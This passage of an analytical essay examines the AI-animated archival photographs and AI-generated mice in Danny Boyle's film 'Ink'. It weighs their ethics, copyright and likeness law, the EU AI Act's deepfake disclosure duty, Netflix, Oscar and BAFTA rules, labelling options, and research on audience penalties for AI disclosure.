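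If Seitz is right, the script misleads viewers about Murdoch's conscience, which matters far more than misleading them about whether Thatcher once turned her head. But that doesn't make the animated photographs acceptable. Viewers know that a screenwriter may simplify a quarrel, and they can check the facts in a biography. They are less prepared for invented newsreel and have no obvious way to check it.

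The shots are also brief, which limits how much they can convey about anyone and makes them a small part of the film's account of history. Their brevity is a better defence against the charge that AI dominated the film than against the charge that it misled people. A sneer can be shown in about a second, and viewers have less time to notice that something is wrong with a short clip than with a long one.

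Another defence is that filmmakers have altered historical footage for decades. In "Forrest Gump" (1994), effects artists put Tom Hanks into newsreel of President Kennedy and changed Kennedy's mouth to fit new dialogue. Kennedy had been dead for 31 years, and few viewers felt deceived, because the joke depended on their knowing that Forrest Gump never met him. A shot that is supposed to blend into real newsreel instead relies on viewers taking it as real.

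Oliver Stone's "JFK" (1991) is a closer precedent for Boyle's film. Stone combined real footage of Kennedy's assassination with new black-and-white scenes, and some critics complained that audiences couldn't tell them apart.

Animation is easier to justify when no adequate record exists. PBS's *Declarations* explains that early American art contains few portrayals of Black people, many of them faceless or caricatured. For the film "Declarations: Black Americans and the Revolutionary War," the filmmakers worked with the artist and researcher Hudson Campbell on generative AI imagery to give their subjects more dignity. Without invented pictures, the film would have had to leave these people unseen or use demeaning images.

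That reasoning is weak in Thatcher's case, because television crews filmed her for decades. A drama can use such footage directly. In "Good Night, and Good Luck" (2005), George Clooney cast actors as the journalists but used real footage of their opponent, Senator Joseph McCarthy. Boyle may have wanted a particular moment that existed only as a photograph, but he hasn't said so.

### Is it worse in a film about The Sun?

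In "Ink", Lamb's paper succeeds by making news more entertaining. The Hollywood Reporter's David Rooney noted that Lamb's staff have to write up every murder or theft like a thriller. Animating an old photograph is a similar choice, because it alters an accurate picture to make it livelier.

Little White Lies argued that Boyle's film becomes "proof of the problem" it describes, and The Film Verdict remarked that he isn't immune to tabloid tactics himself. Both reviews focused more on his style and conclusions than on AI, but the animated photographs fit their complaint. Eggert made the same charge directly about AI, but over money rather than accuracy.

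Boyle could argue that the resemblance is deliberate. The film shows people tipped on their sides and copies the paper's bold graphics, so the artificial archive footage might be another tabloid trick that the audience is meant to catch. But the footage can work as a comment on deception only if people notice the trick, and Boyle hasn't said he intended this.

Boyle also owes his audience less accuracy than Lamb owed his readers, because "Ink" is a drama. That defence is weakest in the closing montage, which The Film Verdict read as blaming the paper's rise for fake news and other modern evils. There the film uses pictures of real people to make a claim about the real world instead of telling Lamb's story. If any of those pictures are AI-generated, they would be harder to excuse than AI images used to enliven a few seconds of the paper's early success.

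On the available evidence, the animated photographs in "Ink" look like a minor fault. They make it harder to tell record from invention, and Boyle probably had other ways to show Thatcher. But no reviewer has identified anything false that the shots imply about anyone. The case against them would be much stronger if the animation turned out to include a revealing gesture, and much weaker if something on screen showed that the pictures were animated.

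### What do documentary makers recommend?

The most relevant professional guidance comes from the Archival Producers Alliance, an American-founded group whose members find and license historical material for films. Stephanie Jenkins, Rachel Antell and Jen Petrucelli founded it in 2023. Jenkins has spent much of her career working with the documentary maker Ken Burns, according to the Society of American Archivists' *Archives in Context*.

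Howzell reports in *Archival Producers Alliance* that Jenkins had discovered producers were already using generative AI to create false historical footage, often with little or no disclosure. The Archival Producers Alliance responded with an open letter, published as *New Documentary Filmmaker Group Calls for Industry to Establish AI Guidelines*. The letter described an implicit promise to audiences that "what is presented as authentic media, is in fact authentic".

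The full guidelines followed in September 2024. PetaPixel's *Guidelines Aim to Help Documentary Filmmakers Using Generative AI Tools* (2024) reported that the group did not reject the technology. It asked filmmakers to prefer primary sources, meaning material from the time, and to think carefully before using AI, according to The Hollywood Reporter India's *As Documentary Producers Release Guidelines for Generative AI, a Multi-Year Initiative Begins*. The guidance also covers insurance, questions that need a lawyer, and what a production should keep track of when it generates new material, according to the Producers Guild of America's *Tool Kit Archival Producers Alliance* (2025).

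The group also warned that careless use of AI could "permanently muddy the historical record" and destroy viewers' trust in documentaries, according to the summary published by the MIT Open Documentary Lab. Eisenstein's "October" similarly muddied the record of the revolution, but software can now produce such images far faster than he could.

The guidelines don't bind Boyle, because the group wrote them for documentaries. Its founders argued in PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries* that a documentary's relationship with its viewers depends on their belief that what it presents as truth is true. A drama doesn't generally promise this, but it benefits from the same belief when it shows newsreel, which is a good reason to apply the documentary standard to that footage.

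By that standard, "Ink" does reasonably well on openness, given the reported credit and Boyle's direct answers, but less well on the preference for primary sources, at least for Thatcher. Nobody outside the production knows what records it kept. A log of each photograph, the software and the changes would let a future archivist separate the animated shots from the real ones. Keeping one for 30 seconds of footage would take very little work.

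### The dispute over "What Jennifer Did"

The Netflix documentary "What Jennifer Did" (2024) shows why such records are useful. It is about Jennifer Pan, a Canadian woman convicted over an attack on her parents. Viewers noticed malformed fingers and odd facial features in photographs of Pan and accused the filmmakers of using AI to alter them. The producer denied that AI was involved. According to *These Six Films and Shows Used AI*, he said the team had edited some images, including by removing identifying details, to protect the people who supplied them.

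Protecting a source is a good reason to change a photograph. It explains an altered background better than it explains strange hands, although editing one part of a picture can damage another. Odd fingers don't prove that someone used AI, because ordinary retouching, compression and enlargement can also produce them. Publishing the originals alongside the edited versions might have settled the matter, but it could also have exposed the people the filmmakers wanted to protect.

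Although the pictures in "What Jennifer Did" didn't move, the authenticity argument applies more strongly to them than to "Ink". A true-crime documentary uses photographs as evidence of what a real person was like, and that person's character matters to the case, whereas a drama about newspapers uses them mainly for atmosphere. However, the use of AI in the Netflix documentary is disputed, while Boyle has confirmed using it in "Ink".

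### Who owns the photograph?

Copyright protects the photographer's work, regardless of who is in the picture. In Britain it normally lasts for 70 years after the end of the year in which the photographer died. A picture taken in 1965 by a photographer who died in 1990 stays in copyright until the end of 2060. Most press photographs from the period of "Ink" are therefore still protected. The owner may be the photographer, a newspaper, an agency or someone who later bought the rights.

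Animating such a photograph normally requires a licence. Under Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, only the owner may copy the work or allow others to copy it, and storing it electronically counts as copying. Uploading the picture to an AI tool makes one copy, and a clip that starts with the picture makes another. The Act has exceptions, such as fair quotation with an acknowledgement, but relying on one to animate a whole photograph for a drama would be risky.

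American law leads to a similar result, but through its rules on derivative works, which are new works based on an existing one. Copyright owners control these, and a moving version of a photograph fits the description well. The main defence is fair use, which lets people use copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2023 in a case about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which Warhol had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The court held that when Warhol's foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine, the portrait served much the same purpose as the photograph, which weighed against fair use. If an archive licenses a photograph to filmmakers, an animated version in a film would also serve a similar purpose.

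A licence to show a photograph doesn't necessarily include permission to alter it or feed it into AI software, so a careful production would get both permissions in writing. Large buyers often have their own terms. In an interview published by the International Documentary Association, an archive licensing representative described extending large streaming companies' discounts to their smaller production partners.

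Hollywood Authentic's reference to Getty images suggests that the production dealt with a professional agency, but it doesn't show what any licence allowed. None of the sources cited here reports that "Ink" lacked permission for its photographs. Distributors and insurers usually ask for proof of rights before a film comes out, so an obvious gap in permissions is less likely.

### Who controls a dead person's face?

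Copyright gives the subject of a photograph no say in how it is used, and Britain had no general right to control the use of one's image when Boyle made "Ink". In 2015, the singer Rihanna won a case against the clothing chain Topshop, which had sold T-shirts with her picture on them under a licence from the photographer. She won because customers might have thought she had approved the shirts, but the Court of Appeal said that celebrities have no broader right over their image. Rihanna's argument would probably be weak against "Ink", because viewers are unlikely to think that Thatcher approved the film.

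The dead have even less protection. British courts don't allow a claim for defaming someone who has died, and data protection law covers only living people. Thatcher's family would probably have no case over a shot of her. A living person might have a case over a misleading animation of themselves, for example if it damaged their reputation.

The government opened a consultation in December 2024 that asked, among other things, whether people need more protection from digital replicas. The University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, has recommended that Britain ratify the Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances, partly to protect performers from false attribution by AI systems. Ratification would help actors but do little for a politician in an old photograph.

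California gives heirs much more control. They can hold rights over a well-known person's likeness for 70 years after death, and since January 2025 those rights have covered digital replicas in films. Anyone who makes or distributes such a replica without consent can owe $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater. The definition could include an animated photograph, because it covers a highly realistic computer-generated version of a recognisable person in a work where they never appeared, or where software has fundamentally changed their appearance or performance.

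However, the California law has broad exceptions for expressive works, including satire, criticism, and fleeting or incidental use. Filmmakers may also portray people as themselves in a documentary, historical or biographical work, even with some fiction added. They lose that last exception if they intentionally give viewers the false impression of watching an authentic recording of the person.

A few seconds of Thatcher as herself in a historical drama would probably fall within these exceptions. Her heirs could argue that the production meant the shot to pass for newsreel, especially if an artist added matching grain. The production could answer that filmmakers who disclose AI in the credits aren't trying to deceive anyone. California's test depends on whether viewers will mistake an invention for a record, which makes it much closer to the ethical argument than British law is.

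Thatcher's heirs might not even get that far. After Princess Diana died, her estate sued the Franklin Mint in California for selling dolls and other souvenirs with her likeness. The American courts applied British law, which recognised no right to control the use of a person's likeness after death, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal of that claim in 2002. Thatcher and the Krays also lived in England. The ruling long predates California's rules on digital replicas, so a court could find that it doesn't apply, but a British family would start at a serious disadvantage.

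## What rules apply to AI in a film like this, and must it be disclosed?

A European Union law probably required the makers of "Ink" to tell audiences about the animated photographs, starting with the Venice premiere. The law requires much less of a drama than of a news report, and it may not cover the mice. Netflix's guidance is stricter, but Netflix wrote it for its own productions. The American and British film academies can ask how filmmakers used AI, but neither has a published rule that would exclude a film for using 30 seconds of it.

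### Netflix's guidance for producers

Netflix published its guidance on generative AI in August 2025, when Tubefilter (2025) reported on it. Producers have to tell Netflix about any use they intend. For low-risk uses that may be enough, according to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*, which quotes the guidance at length. To qualify, a producer must be confident that all of these are true:

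- The output doesn't copy identifiable features of someone else's protected work.
- The software doesn't store the production's material or train on it.
- The team uses a secure version of the tool where possible.
- The generated material is temporary and won't appear in the finished programme.
- AI doesn't replace performances or union-covered work without consent.

The mice in "Ink" fail the fourth test because they appear in the finished film. If Netflix had commissioned the film, the producers would have needed written approval before generating the mice. A designer who used AI to sketch ideas for the newsroom set, then threw the sketches away, could probably have told Netflix without needing its approval.

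The photographs would have needed approval because they appear in the finished film, probably belong to someone else, and show real people. Netflix tells producers not to feed software the likenesses of public figures or dead people without appropriate permissions, and Thatcher belongs to both groups.

Netflix also warns against material that "could be mistaken for real events, people, or statements". Its example is a fake news segment in which a real journalist delivers an invented statement, even if the segment only plays in the background of a scene. Animating Thatcher among real newsreel footage is fairly close to that, although inventing a turn of the head is less serious than inventing a statement. Tubefilter treated this guidance as a ban, but TV Technology quotes softer wording, under which producers should "avoid" such material and consider its intent and impact. A producer could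 argue for using it in a drama, and Netflix could agree.

None of this appears to have bound "Ink". The guidance is for people "producing content for Netflix", and ContentGrip's *Netflix sets AI guardrails for content production partners* also describes it as covering productions made for the platform. Studiocanal financed the film and Netflix bought its share later, and a rule requiring advance permission can't sensibly apply to shots that already exist.

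The purchase contract could still have covered AI. A buyer has good reason to ask what software the filmmakers used and whether they cleared the rights to the photographs, because the buyer could face a legal claim after releasing the film. But the contract isn't public, so it's unclear whether Netflix asked.

This is a little odd for subscribers, because the same 30 seconds would need written approval in a film Netflix commissioned but perhaps not in one it bought. Netflix bases its advice about misleading footage on the idea that audiences should be able to trust what they see, which applies equally to both films. The distinction makes more sense as a way of managing producers, since Netflix can watch a finished film before deciding whether to buy it.

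The passages that TV Technology quotes also don't require anyone to tell viewers that AI was used. A producer could follow them, get approval for every shot and still leave AI out of the credits.

### The Oscars

A feature film needs a qualifying cinema release in 2026 to compete for the next Oscars, according to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026). "Ink" opens in selected American cinemas on 11 December, so its release can qualify if the run meets the Academy's other conditions. The final deadline for entering features was 12 November, but none of the sources cited here reports whether anyone entered "Ink".

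In the acting categories, the Academy will consider only roles that appear in the film's legal billing and are "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". This rule applies to individual performances and doesn't bar a film from competing. If a film included an AI-generated prime minister, she couldn't be nominated, but a human actor playing opposite her could. Pearce, O'Connell and Foy performed their roles in "Ink", so the animated photographs don't disqualify them.

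The word "demonstrably" suggests that a producer may have to prove that a person gave the performance. That could be difficult if software has heavily altered an actor's face or voice, but it should be easy for "Ink", since the crew filmed its leading actors on set.

Screenplays must also be written by humans. Graham adapted "Ink" from his own play, which opened five years before ChatGPT came out, and nobody has suggested that he used AI for the script.

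For everything else, the Academy has a more general principle that AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination. This wording first appeared a year earlier in the Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*. Euronews' *Oscars new rules announced* (2026) confirmed that it remains in the current rules. But voters must also consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship".

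Those two instructions seem to conflict, because a voter who finds too little human authorship will mark the film down for using AI. They are compatible if the Academy means that voters shouldn't penalise filmmakers for using a tool or reward them for work that software did. On that reading, the AI in "Ink" should make almost no difference to Boyle's chances as a director. It could matter more for visual effects, where a few generated shots might be a noticeable part of the work being judged. Members must watch a three-minute before-and-after reel of the effects to vote in that category's final round, so a team that included the mice should expect questions about who made them.

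The Academy can ask for more information about how a production used AI and what people contributed. Its summary of the rules doesn't require filmmakers to disclose that information unless asked, or to tell audiences.

### The BAFTA Film Awards

BAFTA (2026), the British film academy, announced a similar approach on 22 July 2026. Its awards recognise "outstanding human achievement in originating, shaping and realising the final artistic outcome", whatever tools the filmmakers used. If generative AI is relevant to judging a film, BAFTA can ask how the production used it and how much creative work people did.

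"Ink" opens in British cinemas on 8 January 2027, before the 19 February cut-off for the 2027 BAFTA awards. It would also need the equivalent of 70 screenings to qualify in most categories, or 350 for Best Film. BAFTA scheduled the list of entered films for publication on 4 December 2026, and that list should show whether "Ink" is competing.

Unlike the Academy, BAFTA has no specific rule on human acting. Its performance categories are open to "all individual performers", except for performances in which another actor dubbed all the dialogue. BAFTA could presumably still reject an AI-generated actor, since its awards are for human achievement. Filmmakers are unlikely to enter an animated photograph for an acting award anyway.

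Judging by the Academy's summary of its process, BAFTA is more likely than the Academy to learn about AI without asking, because BAFTA entrants have to upload the film's opening and closing credits. If the credits of "Ink" disclose generative AI, as GamesRadar+ reported, BAFTA would receive that disclosure with the entry. An effects team can also submit a statement explaining how it made the key elements. The statement is optional but must fairly reflect the work.

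Under its rulebook, BAFTA can also revoke an entry or nomination if the entrant supplied false information, or if the film's makers are found to have used "duplicitous and/or illegal methods". A producer who told BAFTA that an artist had made AI-generated mice by hand would therefore be in much more trouble than one who admitted using AI.

Neither academy's published AI rules would make "Ink" ineligible. How voters might respond to the AI is a separate matter.

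### Film festivals

The coverage of "Ink" doesn't mention an AI rule at Venice, Telluride or Toronto, and all three festivals showed the film. They may still have such rules, since a festival might require disclosure only on its entry form. If the festival copies carried the AI credit, the organisers could have known about the use of AI.

Festivals also need formal rules less than awards bodies do. An academy has to apply the same conditions to hundreds of entries, while a festival's programmers can turn down any film they dislike. A festival could refuse AI films for years without publishing a policy, or accept one because the director is famous.

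### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 50 requires people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act's definition of a deepfake is broader than the everyday meaning, which is usually a video with somebody's face swapped in. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), guidance from the EU's executive that companies can choose to sign, reprints the definition. A deepfake is an image, sound or video that:

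- somebody generated or manipulated with AI;
- resembles an "existing" person, object, place, entity or event; and
- would wrongly strike someone as genuine or true.

An animated photograph of Thatcher probably meets all three conditions. It looks like her, and viewers could easily take it for real newsreel. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, so Boyle's motives wouldn't matter.

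The word "existing" more naturally distinguishes real people from imaginary ones, so it would cover Thatcher, although a lawyer for the production could object that she is dead. If the word excluded the dead, anyone could fake a politician's confession without a label as soon as the politician died, which would be a strange gap in a law about deception.

Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists the factors in the Commission's guidelines, which include how closely the content resembles its subject and what the likely audience expects. Cinema audiences expect actors and visual effects, but have much less reason to expect an AI-generated clip among the archive footage.

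The mice probably fall outside the definition. They don't look like any particular mouse, and the audience doesn't learn anything false from them. A realistic AI clip of mice overrunning the kitchen of a named restaurant would be different, because the restaurant exists and viewers could believe it had an infestation.

Article 50 sets a lighter duty for a deepfake in an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". The people responsible still have to disclose that the work contains such material, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". A filmmaker doesn't have to put a warning across Thatcher's face, for example.

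"Ink" should qualify for the lighter duty. Stephenson Harwood warns that the Commission interprets these categories strictly, and a drama about real events that includes newsreel is a less obvious case than a fantasy film. But few viewers would mistake nearly two hours of well-known actors performing Graham's dialogue for a documentary.

It's less clear whether an end credit is enough. Article 50 also requires that people get the information clearly, and no later than their first exposure to the content. An audience sees the animated Thatcher before the credits, so on a plain reading the credit comes too late. The producers could answer that the law specifically protects the enjoyment of artistic works, and that audiences are used to finding technical information at the end. The Commission's code exempts artistic works from its usual rules on placing labels and has separate provisions for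 them, which a distributor would need to check before relying on an end credit alone. A short notice before the film would reach viewers in time without interrupting it.

### Who would have to comply?

The duty falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains that this means whoever takes responsibility for deciding whether and how to use the system, even if they don't operate the software themselves.

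Who counts as the deployer for "Ink" depends on how the production ordered the shots. If the producers told an effects company to animate the photographs with AI and controlled how it did so, the production was the deployer. If they asked only for moving photographs and the company chose the method, the effects company may have been the deployer. Boyle's remark that "we" animate the photographs suggests it was the production, but people often say "we" about work they paid someone else to do.

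Studiocanal is releasing the film in France, but that alone wouldn't make it responsible. According to the guidelines, a company that only distributes someone else's AI content isn't a deployer, nor is one that commissions work without controlling whether or how the maker uses AI. Studiocanal paid for the whole production, so it may have had more influence than an ordinary distributor. If it took part in the decision to use AI, it could have to comply. The same reasoning applies to Lucky Red, which bought the Italian rights and presumably had no say in the effects.

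The duty can apply to a British production company even though Britain has left the EU. The European Commission says that the rule covers deployers outside the EU if they foresee that people there will see the result, such as when they authorise its distribution there. The makers of "Ink" premiered it in Italy and were working with a French company that releases films across Europe, so they almost certainly foresaw that people in the EU would see it. If someone had smuggled a pirated copy of an unreleased film into France, the makers wouldn't be responsible for labelling that copy.

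The Commission also expects deployers to arrange for their disclosure to reach the audience, for example through contracts with distributors. A producer who put a notice at the start of "Ink" could require Studiocanal and Lucky Red to keep it there. The Act doesn't cover screenings in London or New York, but most producers would find it simpler to make one version of the film for all countries.

The guidelines themselves aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

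### Has the start date moved?

The duty to disclose deepfakes began on 2 August 2026 as planned, but the EU postponed other parts of the Act, which has caused some confusion. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved the rules for high-risk AI systems from that date to 2 December 2027. Those rules concern uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants, so they don't apply to AI-generated mice in a film.

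The AI Omnibus delayed one part of Article 50, which makes companies that supply generative AI mark its output in a form that other software can detect, such as an invisible watermark. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems on the market before 2 August, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The duty falls on the software company, not on Boyle. The production probably generated its shots well before either date, so they may carry no mark.

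The production might also argue that it made the animated photographs before the disclosure duty began. That argument looks weak because Article 50 requires disclosure when people first see the content, and festival audiences first saw "Ink" on 2 September. A court could still disagree.

A company that breaks the disclosure rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies. A regulator is unlikely to fine a drama that mentioned AI in its credits. The production may have included the AI credit because of the Act, but the coverage doesn't explain why.

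### How the rules apply to "Ink"

| Rule | Does it cover these shots? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix's guidance | Probably not, because Netflix didn't commission the film | Written approval for AI footage in the finished work |
| Oscar rules for films of 2026 | Only if someone entered the film | Human acting and writing in the relevant categories; the Academy can ask about AI |
| BAFTA rules for 2027 | Only if someone entered the film | Human achievement; BAFTA can ask about AI and revoke entries that contain false information |
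| Venice, Telluride and Toronto festivals | No AI rule reported | Unknown |
| AI Act, disclosure of deepfakes | Probably the photographs; probably not the mice | The deployer must disclose them in a way that doesn't spoil the film |
| AI Act, machine-readable marking | It applies to the software company, and the shots probably predate it | A mark that other software can detect |

### A credit, a notice or a label?

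A line in the end credits doesn't interrupt the film, and it can be detailed enough to name each photograph and the software that animated it, which would help archivists and journalists later. Its main weakness is that many people never read it. The reviewer for One Mann's Movies missed the one in "Ink", though film critics are presumably more likely than most people to stay to the end. Viewers at home may miss it too, because streaming services often shrink the credits to advertise something else.

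A notice before the film would reach nearly everyone in the cinema. The makers of "Ink" can't easily object to notices on principle, because the film already has one about the missing Fox News footage. A notice that said only "This film contains AI imagery" wouldn't identify what was artificial, and could make viewers doubt the real newsreel. A better notice would say that the production used AI to animate photographs of particular people, and that the other archive footage is real, if it is. Most viewers could read that in about ten seconds. They might then spend some of the film looking for the AI shots, which is a real but fairly small drawback for a thriller.

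A label on the shot is the most precise option. The European Commission's code describes one for ordinary deepfakes, although it doesn't apply the same placement rules to artistic works. The letters "AI" appear in a clear part of the picture, such as the top right corner, at the start of the video and, where possible, at intervals. The code encourages signatories to keep the label on screen throughout the artificial part, and they can also add what the software changed, such as a face. One reason for repeating the label is that people share screenshots and short clips. A label in the picture is more likely to remain when someone posts a five-second clip of Thatcher online.

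In a cinema, the same label could distract viewers from the story just as the film jumps forward in time, and in a fast montage a picture might disappear before anyone had read the label. Boyle might have been able to make a label work by styling it like The Sun's graphics, which "Ink" already imitates, so that it looked like part of the design. An invisible watermark would avoid the distraction and could help a website identify a copied clip, but it wouldn't inform the audience.

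The best choice for the photographs in "Ink" would have been a specific notice at the start and a detailed list in the credits. This would have informed viewers in time, protected their trust in the newsreel and kept labels off the pictures. A label on the shot itself would be worth the distraction if the animation made Thatcher appear to speak or show contempt for someone, because viewers could remember that as something she really did. The mice need only a line in the credits, because whether a real mouse ran across the newsroom floor doesn't affect anyone's understanding of The Sun.

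## Does admitting to AI hurt a film with audiences and awards voters?

People tend to think a little less of a picture or a story once they learn that AI made it. It's much less clear that this has happened to "Ink". Its reviews didn't obviously get worse after Boyle's confirmation that he had used AI became public on 5 September 2026. One forecaster later dropped the film from their Oscar predictions, but other things could explain that. There are no ticket sales to judge by yet, because the film doesn't open in cinemas until 11 December.

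### Reviews of "Ink" before and after

On 2 September, the day of the Venice premiere, 87 percent of critics on Rotten Tomatoes liked "Ink", and critics' scores on Metacritic averaged 81 out of 100, according to *Oscar Predictions* (2026), a post by an awards blogger.

The first reviewers mostly argued about Boyle's style and how he treated Murdoch and Lamb. Guy Lodge of Variety, quoted in Criterion's round-up, called the film "riveting and needling". Screen Daily's critic thought it "could be an awards-season player" but found the ending heavy-handed. Kandil (2026), in *'Ink' Review*, gave it two and a half stars, complaining that the script was too kind to its subjects and that Boyle's showy camera techniques didn't suit the story. Neither Screen Daily's review nor Kandil's mentions AI. The Little White Lies critic did object to the AI-generated Thatcher, but also disliked the dialogue,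 the female characters and the final montage, so the review would probably have been negative without her.

Later critics weren't noticeably harsher. Eggert, who called the AI a shortcut, still gave the film three stars out of four in November and described watching it as thrilling. One Mann's Movies gave it four out of five in October but asked why Boyle had bothered with AI.

But these are different people with different tastes, and a handful of reviews can't show a small change. A fair comparison would need a large number of reviews from each period, or the same critics to score the film twice. Critics who reviewed it in Venice had little reason to review it again.

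The closest thing to a second review comes from Zee, who thought the film was "really, really good" when the end credits rolled in Toronto but felt "complicated" about it by the end of the question session. The film itself can't explain the change, since Zee had already seen all of it.

However, the reminder about the AI, Boyle's answer or the shout from the audience could each have changed Zee's opinion, and a better answer might not have changed it.

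For both Zee and Eggert, the AI seems to have hurt the film's moral authority more than its entertainment value. Eggert wrote that it "brings the production's righteousness into question". An action comedy with the same mice would have less moral authority to lose, because it wouldn't be criticising others for putting profit first.

### The Oscar forecasts

When Netflix bought the film in July, Awards Radar's *Netflix Acquires Danny Boyle's 'Ink'* (2026) called it "another potential awards vehicle". *Oscar Predictions* was more doubtful. At the end of August it ranked the film 11th for Best Picture, one place short of a nomination, and the Venice reviews didn't change that view. It thought Guy Pearce was the only actor with a real chance, and that the film might also compete for adapted screenplay and editing.

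Its position got worse in the autumn. The table shows the same blogger's rankings from the October and November editions of *99th Academy Awards Predictions*.

| Date | Best Picture | Pearce, supporting actor | Adapted screenplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 August | 11th | Not stated | Not stated |
| 12 October | Outside the top 15 | 9th | 8th |
| 25 October | Outside the top 15 | 9th | 9th |
| 10 November | Outside the top 15 | Outside the top 10 | Outside the top 10 |

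The 12 October edition gives conflicting figures for Pearce's previous rank, fifth and sixth. By 10 November, "Ink" had disappeared from every category on the list, and the blogger didn't say why.

The timing fits other explanations just as well as the idea that the AI hurt the film. A film can fall in the rankings because others rise. Andrew Garfield went from unranked to third for supporting actor in one update. "You Can See Everything", a documentary about the disgraced businesswoman Elizabeth Holmes, went from outside the top 15 to third for Best Picture in two weeks, after unusually strong ticket sales. "Fjord" dropped off the Best Picture list in November, and the blogger mentioned no controversy about that film either.

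Netflix also has a stronger contender in "The Black Ball", which the blogger ranked second for Best Picture. On 2 September, before Boyle's interview, the blogger had predicted that Netflix would concentrate its Oscar campaign on that film. Some voters may also resist Netflix itself. Awards Daily's *NextGen Oscarwatcher Best Picture the Netflix Dilemma and the Venice Conundrum* (2025) argued that the Academy had repeatedly rejected the company's films for Best Picture, partly because voters dislike Netflix's methods.

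The festivals may have done little to help any contender. Pond (2026), in *Where Does the Best Picture Oscar Race Stand After the Lackluster Festivals?*, wrote that Venice, Telluride and Toronto had been underwhelming and revealed less than usual about the race. According to Pond, more than 10,000 Academy members will vote on the nominations in early January. One blogger's guess is weak evidence of what those voters think, and even weaker evidence of why they think it.

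### What a label does in an experiment

Researchers can avoid these problems by showing everyone the same work and telling only some people, chosen at random, that AI made it. If the two groups rate it differently, the label is the likely cause.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans report 16 experiments of this kind, run between March 2023 and June 2024. About 27,000 participants judged pieces of creative writing, and telling them that AI was involved lowered their ratings by 6.2 percent on average. The researchers varied the type of writing and the way people judged it, but almost nothing they tried removed the penalty.

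A penalty of that size would lower a film's score from 8 out of 10 to about 7.5. That could matter in a close awards race, but most viewers who liked the film would still like it.

People show a similar prejudice against AI pictures. *Bias against AI Art Can Enhance Perceptions of Human Creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reported six experiments with 2,965 participants. People valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made, even if they said they couldn't tell it from human work. They also valued it less when they believed a person had made it with AI. That result is relevant to "Ink", where artists probably chose and finished the generated clips.

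The label can even reverse people's preferences. In BusinessWorld's *Netflix is now using generative AI*, the psychology researcher Edward White describes a study in Frontiers in Psychology. Participants preferred the AI-generated artworks when they didn't know where the works came from, but thought the same works less authentic and less creative when they learned that AI had made them. White gives no sample size or effect size, so his summary supports the other results that the label lowers people's opinion of a work, but adds little about how much.

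All of these experiments exaggerate the likely effect on "Ink" because they told participants that AI had made or helped make the whole work they were judging, whereas AI made less than 1 percent of the film. If the penalty shrank in proportion, 30 seconds of AI material would barely hurt the film. But people may not scale their judgments that way, and the fact that some participants marked down collaborative art suggests that some people don't.

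The other difference is that participants had just read the label. Many people who watch "Ink" won't know about the AI, and others will have forgotten, as Zee had. If one viewer in five remembers it and each takes half a point off the score, the average falls by only 0.1 points. But a film can suffer in ways that these experiments don't measure. A few people might refuse to see it, and their views wouldn't be included in the ratings.

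Netflix or Studiocanal could test this by inviting people to previews and telling half of them about the AI first. Everyone would see the same version of the film and then score it out of 10. If scores typically vary by about 2 points between people, the company would need about 250 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of half a point. To detect a drop of 0.1, which festival reviews could not reveal, it would need about 6,300 in each group.

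Opinion surveys reach more people, but their questions are often too broad. ScreenHub's *Progress or slop?* cited a survey in which 40 percent of Australians agreed that generative AI would harm Australian society, while 16 percent disagreed. Someone who worries about AI and unemployment could easily agree and still not mind an AI-generated mouse in a film. Pollsters would learn more by asking separately about background effects, animated photographs of real people, AI actors and AI scripts, because the objections to each are different. They should also ask about films people have seen, since people can say they would boycott a film without having to follow through.

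### What happened to other films

The horror film "Late Night with the Devil" (2024), set during a live television show in 1977, is the closest precedent for "Ink" because it also used a small amount of AI to decorate a period story. Viewers noticed odd-looking title cards, and the directors, Colin and Cameron Cairnes, told Variety that they had used AI for three still images, which artists had then edited. The images appear very briefly.

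Some people called for a boycott, but the film took $2.8 million in its first weekend in American cinemas, the best opening its distributor, IFC Films, had ever had. The row clearly didn't stop a well-reviewed horror film from finding an audience, though it may have cost the film some ticket sales or made more people aware of it.

"The Brutalist" is a better test of how awards voters react. Its editor, Dávid Jancsó, told the technology site RedShark News in January 2025 that the production had used software from Respeecher to improve Adrien Brody's and Felicity Jones's Hungarian pronunciation, and generative AI for some architectural images near the end of the film. The director, Brady Corbet, responded that the performances were the actors' own, that the software had changed only certain sounds in the Hungarian dialogue, and that AI had not created the film's buildings.

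Most of the coverage of the AI in "The Brutalist" appeared after Academy members had finished voting on the nominations, so we can't tell much from its ten nominations about how the news affected voters. But the final vote came in February, when anyone following the race could have read about the AI. Adrien Brody still won the Oscar for Best Actor, and the film also won for its cinematography and music.

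Brody's win shows that voters can forgive AI in a performance, at least when it adjusts the pronunciation of a second language. The AI may still have lost him votes, but the Academy doesn't publish the count. "Anora" also beat "The Brutalist" for Best Picture, and nobody can tell whether the AI contributed.

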